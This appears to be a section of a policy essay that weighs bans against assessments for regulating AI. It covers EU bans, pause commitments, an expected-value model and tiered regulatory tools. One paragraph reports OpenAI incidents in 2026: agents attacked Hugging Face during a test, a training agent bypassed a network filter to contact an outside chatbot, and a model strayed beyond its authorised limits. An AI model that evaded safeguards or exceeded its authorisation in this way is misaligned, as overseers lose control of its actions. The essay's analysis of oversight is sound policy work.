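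Article 5 also contains a ban with exceptions that require an assessment. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as searching for a kidnapped child. To use an exception, they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and must first complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The practice is therefore prohibited unless the police can justify an exception, whereas NEPA leaves the final decision to the agency.

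All these bans concern harms that lawmakers could describe in advance. None would stop a company from training a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Banned outcomes and capabilities

Campaigners have asked for international bans aimed at larger harms. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described it as an appeal. They trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable however well people manage them.

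Those treaties also show that bans depend heavily on verification. Inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

If governments agreed that no AI system may cause a pandemic, nobody could prove a breach until people were ill, and a fine would then be pointless. To enforce the ban beforehand, governments would have to forbid something earlier that an inspector can observe. They could ban models that pass a stated test of biological skill, but a developer learns the result only after training the model. They could ban training runs above a certain size, but computing power would be as crude a filter here as it is for fixed duties. Or they could forbid developers from connecting certain models to laboratory equipment.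 That rule is easy to define, but someone could break it in private.

The closer a ban is to the feared outcome, the better it matches what people want to prevent, but the later anyone can detect a breach. A ban on a capability also depends on the same tests as an assessment, so if testers miss a dangerous ability, they will approve the model under either rule.

### Conditional stops

Some developers have voluntarily promised to stop if their models become too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over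 its competitors.

One argument for this change is that a developer can't stop its competitors by stopping alone. But a developer is most tempted to skip safeguards when its competitors are closest, so the exception applies when the promise would matter most.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved a model planned for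 October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop at short notice, even under commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that promises to pause are reliable, since the main pauses followed incidents and OpenAI decided when each could end. Outsiders mostly know about the pauses because the company announced them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators could confirm that a pause was real, but they would need permission to report a breach publicly. California's law helps a little, since a promise to pause binds a large developer for as long as it remains in the developer's published safety plan.

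### When a ban does better than an assessment

The choice between a ban and an assessment depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a proposed system has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe system brings a benefit B, while a dangerous one causes a harm H and brings no benefit. An assessment catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones.

- The expected benefit with an assessment is 0.99 × 0.90 × B = 0.891B.
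- The expected harm with an assessment is 0.01 × 0.10 × H = 0.001H.

A ban brings neither the benefit nor the harm, so it is better than assessment when 0.001H is greater than 0.891B, or when the harm is more than 891 times the benefit. If the assessment catches only half of the dangerous systems, the expected harm rises to 0.005H, and the ban is better when the harm is more than 178 times the benefit. Releasing everything unchecked is best when the harm is small, because an assessment also blocks some safe systems.

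| Dangerous systems caught | No check is best | Assessment is best | Ban is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | H below 10B | 10B to 8,910B | H above 8,910B |
| 90% | H below 11B | 11B to 891B | H above 891B |
| 50% | H below 20B | 20B to 178B | H above 178B |

Better tests therefore make assessment the right tool in many more cases, which gives people who want fewer bans a good reason to fund such tests.

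The assumption that a dangerous system brings no benefit makes little difference, because the threshold would rise only from 891 to 892 if the system brought the full benefit B before causing the harm. The assumption that everyone obeys the ban matters much more. Suppose 5 per cent of the systems appear despite the ban, without any check, from people who would have accepted an assessment. The ban is then better only if the harm is more than about 1,680 times the benefit. If 10 per cent appear, the ban is never better, however large the harm, because it lets through at least as many dangerous systems as the assessment would have missed. Broughel, Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry. It does not affect the comparison if the same people would have ignored the assessment too.

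### When the harm has no stable average

H in this calculation is the average harm from a dangerous system, which has no stable value if the losses have a very fat tail. In the earlier Pareto example with an exponent of 0.5, suppose the smallest possible harm equals the benefit. If no loss can exceed 10,000 times the benefit, the average harm is 199 times the benefit, and the assessment that catches 90 per cent is the better choice. If losses can reach a million times the benefit, the average is 1,999 times the benefit and the ban is better. The better choice changes when the limit is about 200,000 times the benefit, and no record of past losses would show whether the true limit is above or below that.

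If nobody can justify an upper limit on the possible losses, a government can set a maximum acceptable chance of an unrecoverable loss instead of comparing averages. Suppose it accepts a chance of one in a million per system, and every dangerous system would cause such a loss if released. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the assessment would have to catch 99.99 per cent of dangerous systems. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to examine about 30,000 systems known to be dangerous and miss none.

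Nobody could run such a trial, so an assessment alone could not justify going ahead. The government would have to forbid the activity until something else had reduced the risk, such as a barrier that works even if the assessment is wrong. The one-in-a-million figure is a political choice and may be no easier to agree on than a limit on losses, but voters can understand and dispute it more easily than an assumption about a distribution's exponent.

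### Scrutiny that rises with reach

Few activities have a reliable estimate of H, so officials need a simpler way to decide which ones deserve the strictest treatment. Tsuda proposes sorting them by whether the harm can stay local. He calls this a bulkhead rule, after the watertight walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest.

Tsuda proposes changing both of NEPA's thresholds for any harm that could spread beyond the project's area. The agency could no longer leave out such a harm as unforeseeable, and would have to presume it was significant. To avoid writing a full environmental impact statement, the agency would need to give a rational explanation of why the harm was not significant. Local harms would stay under the existing rules.

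For the wetland road, felling trees on the building site is a local harm, but a foreign grass planted on the embankment could spread down the river. The county would therefore have to study the grass fully or explain why it posed no significant threat, though it wouldn't need to predict how far the grass would spread. Tsuda wants agencies to identify what a plan could damage if it failed, without inventing a detailed story or a precise probability.

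The rule is still procedural, so an agency could go ahead once it had written the full statement. Tsuda expects the extra work and public attention to push agencies towards smaller projects, where they can make mistakes and learn from them. He accepts that agencies would also drop some useful projects and that the public might overreact to remote dangers. In 2021 he thought courts could read the rule into NEPA. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges in strong terms to defer to agencies, so the rule now seems unlikely to take effect without a new law.

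The idea transfers fairly well to AI, because a system's reach is often easier to establish than its danger. The dentist's pricing plan affects her own patients, while a fault in a model that a thousand practices use affects all of them. A regulator could presume that a model with that many users needs a full outside assessment, and let the developer argue otherwise. Tsuda leaves out harms that depend on an independent act by someone else, which would have to change for AI because it would exclude deliberate misuse.

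### Matching the tool to the harm

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal that combines firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. A government could apply this by choosing a default for each kind of harm and then deciding what evidence can change that default.

| Kind of harm | Example | Main tool | Supporting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable and local | A loan model refuses people who would repay | Assessment before use, then monitoring | Compensation and a right to appeal |
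| Known, with a safeguard that works | Thieves copy a model's weights | Fixed duty to secure the weights | Assessment to find gaps in the security |
| Recoverable but widely shared | One fault disables a thousand clinics | Full outside assessment by default | Fixed duty to keep a backup; limits on dependence |
| Harmful whenever it happens | Sexual images of someone who has not consented | Outright ban | Fixed duty to block requests, with tests of the blocks |
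| Irreversible and able to spread, with a plausible mechanism | A model could help an amateur start a pandemic | Ban until the developer meets stated conditions | Safety case, outside tests and physical barriers |

In the first row, the bank may use its loan model unless the assessment finds a problem. In the last row, the developer may not proceed unless a safety case and independent tests convince a regulator. An inconclusive result, like that of the trial with 153 novices, would therefore stop the developer but not the bank.

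Developers also have to be able to meet the conditions. Requiring proof that a model is safe would amount to a permanent ban, because no number of tests can prove it. A regulator could instead require that outside teams fail to get past the safeguards within a fixed number of weeks, that suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA, and that the developer can withdraw the model within an hour. The withdrawal requirement rules out publishing the weights. For other models, the ban could expire on a set date unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons. That would guard against a repeat of the red flag law, which stayed in force for 31 years.
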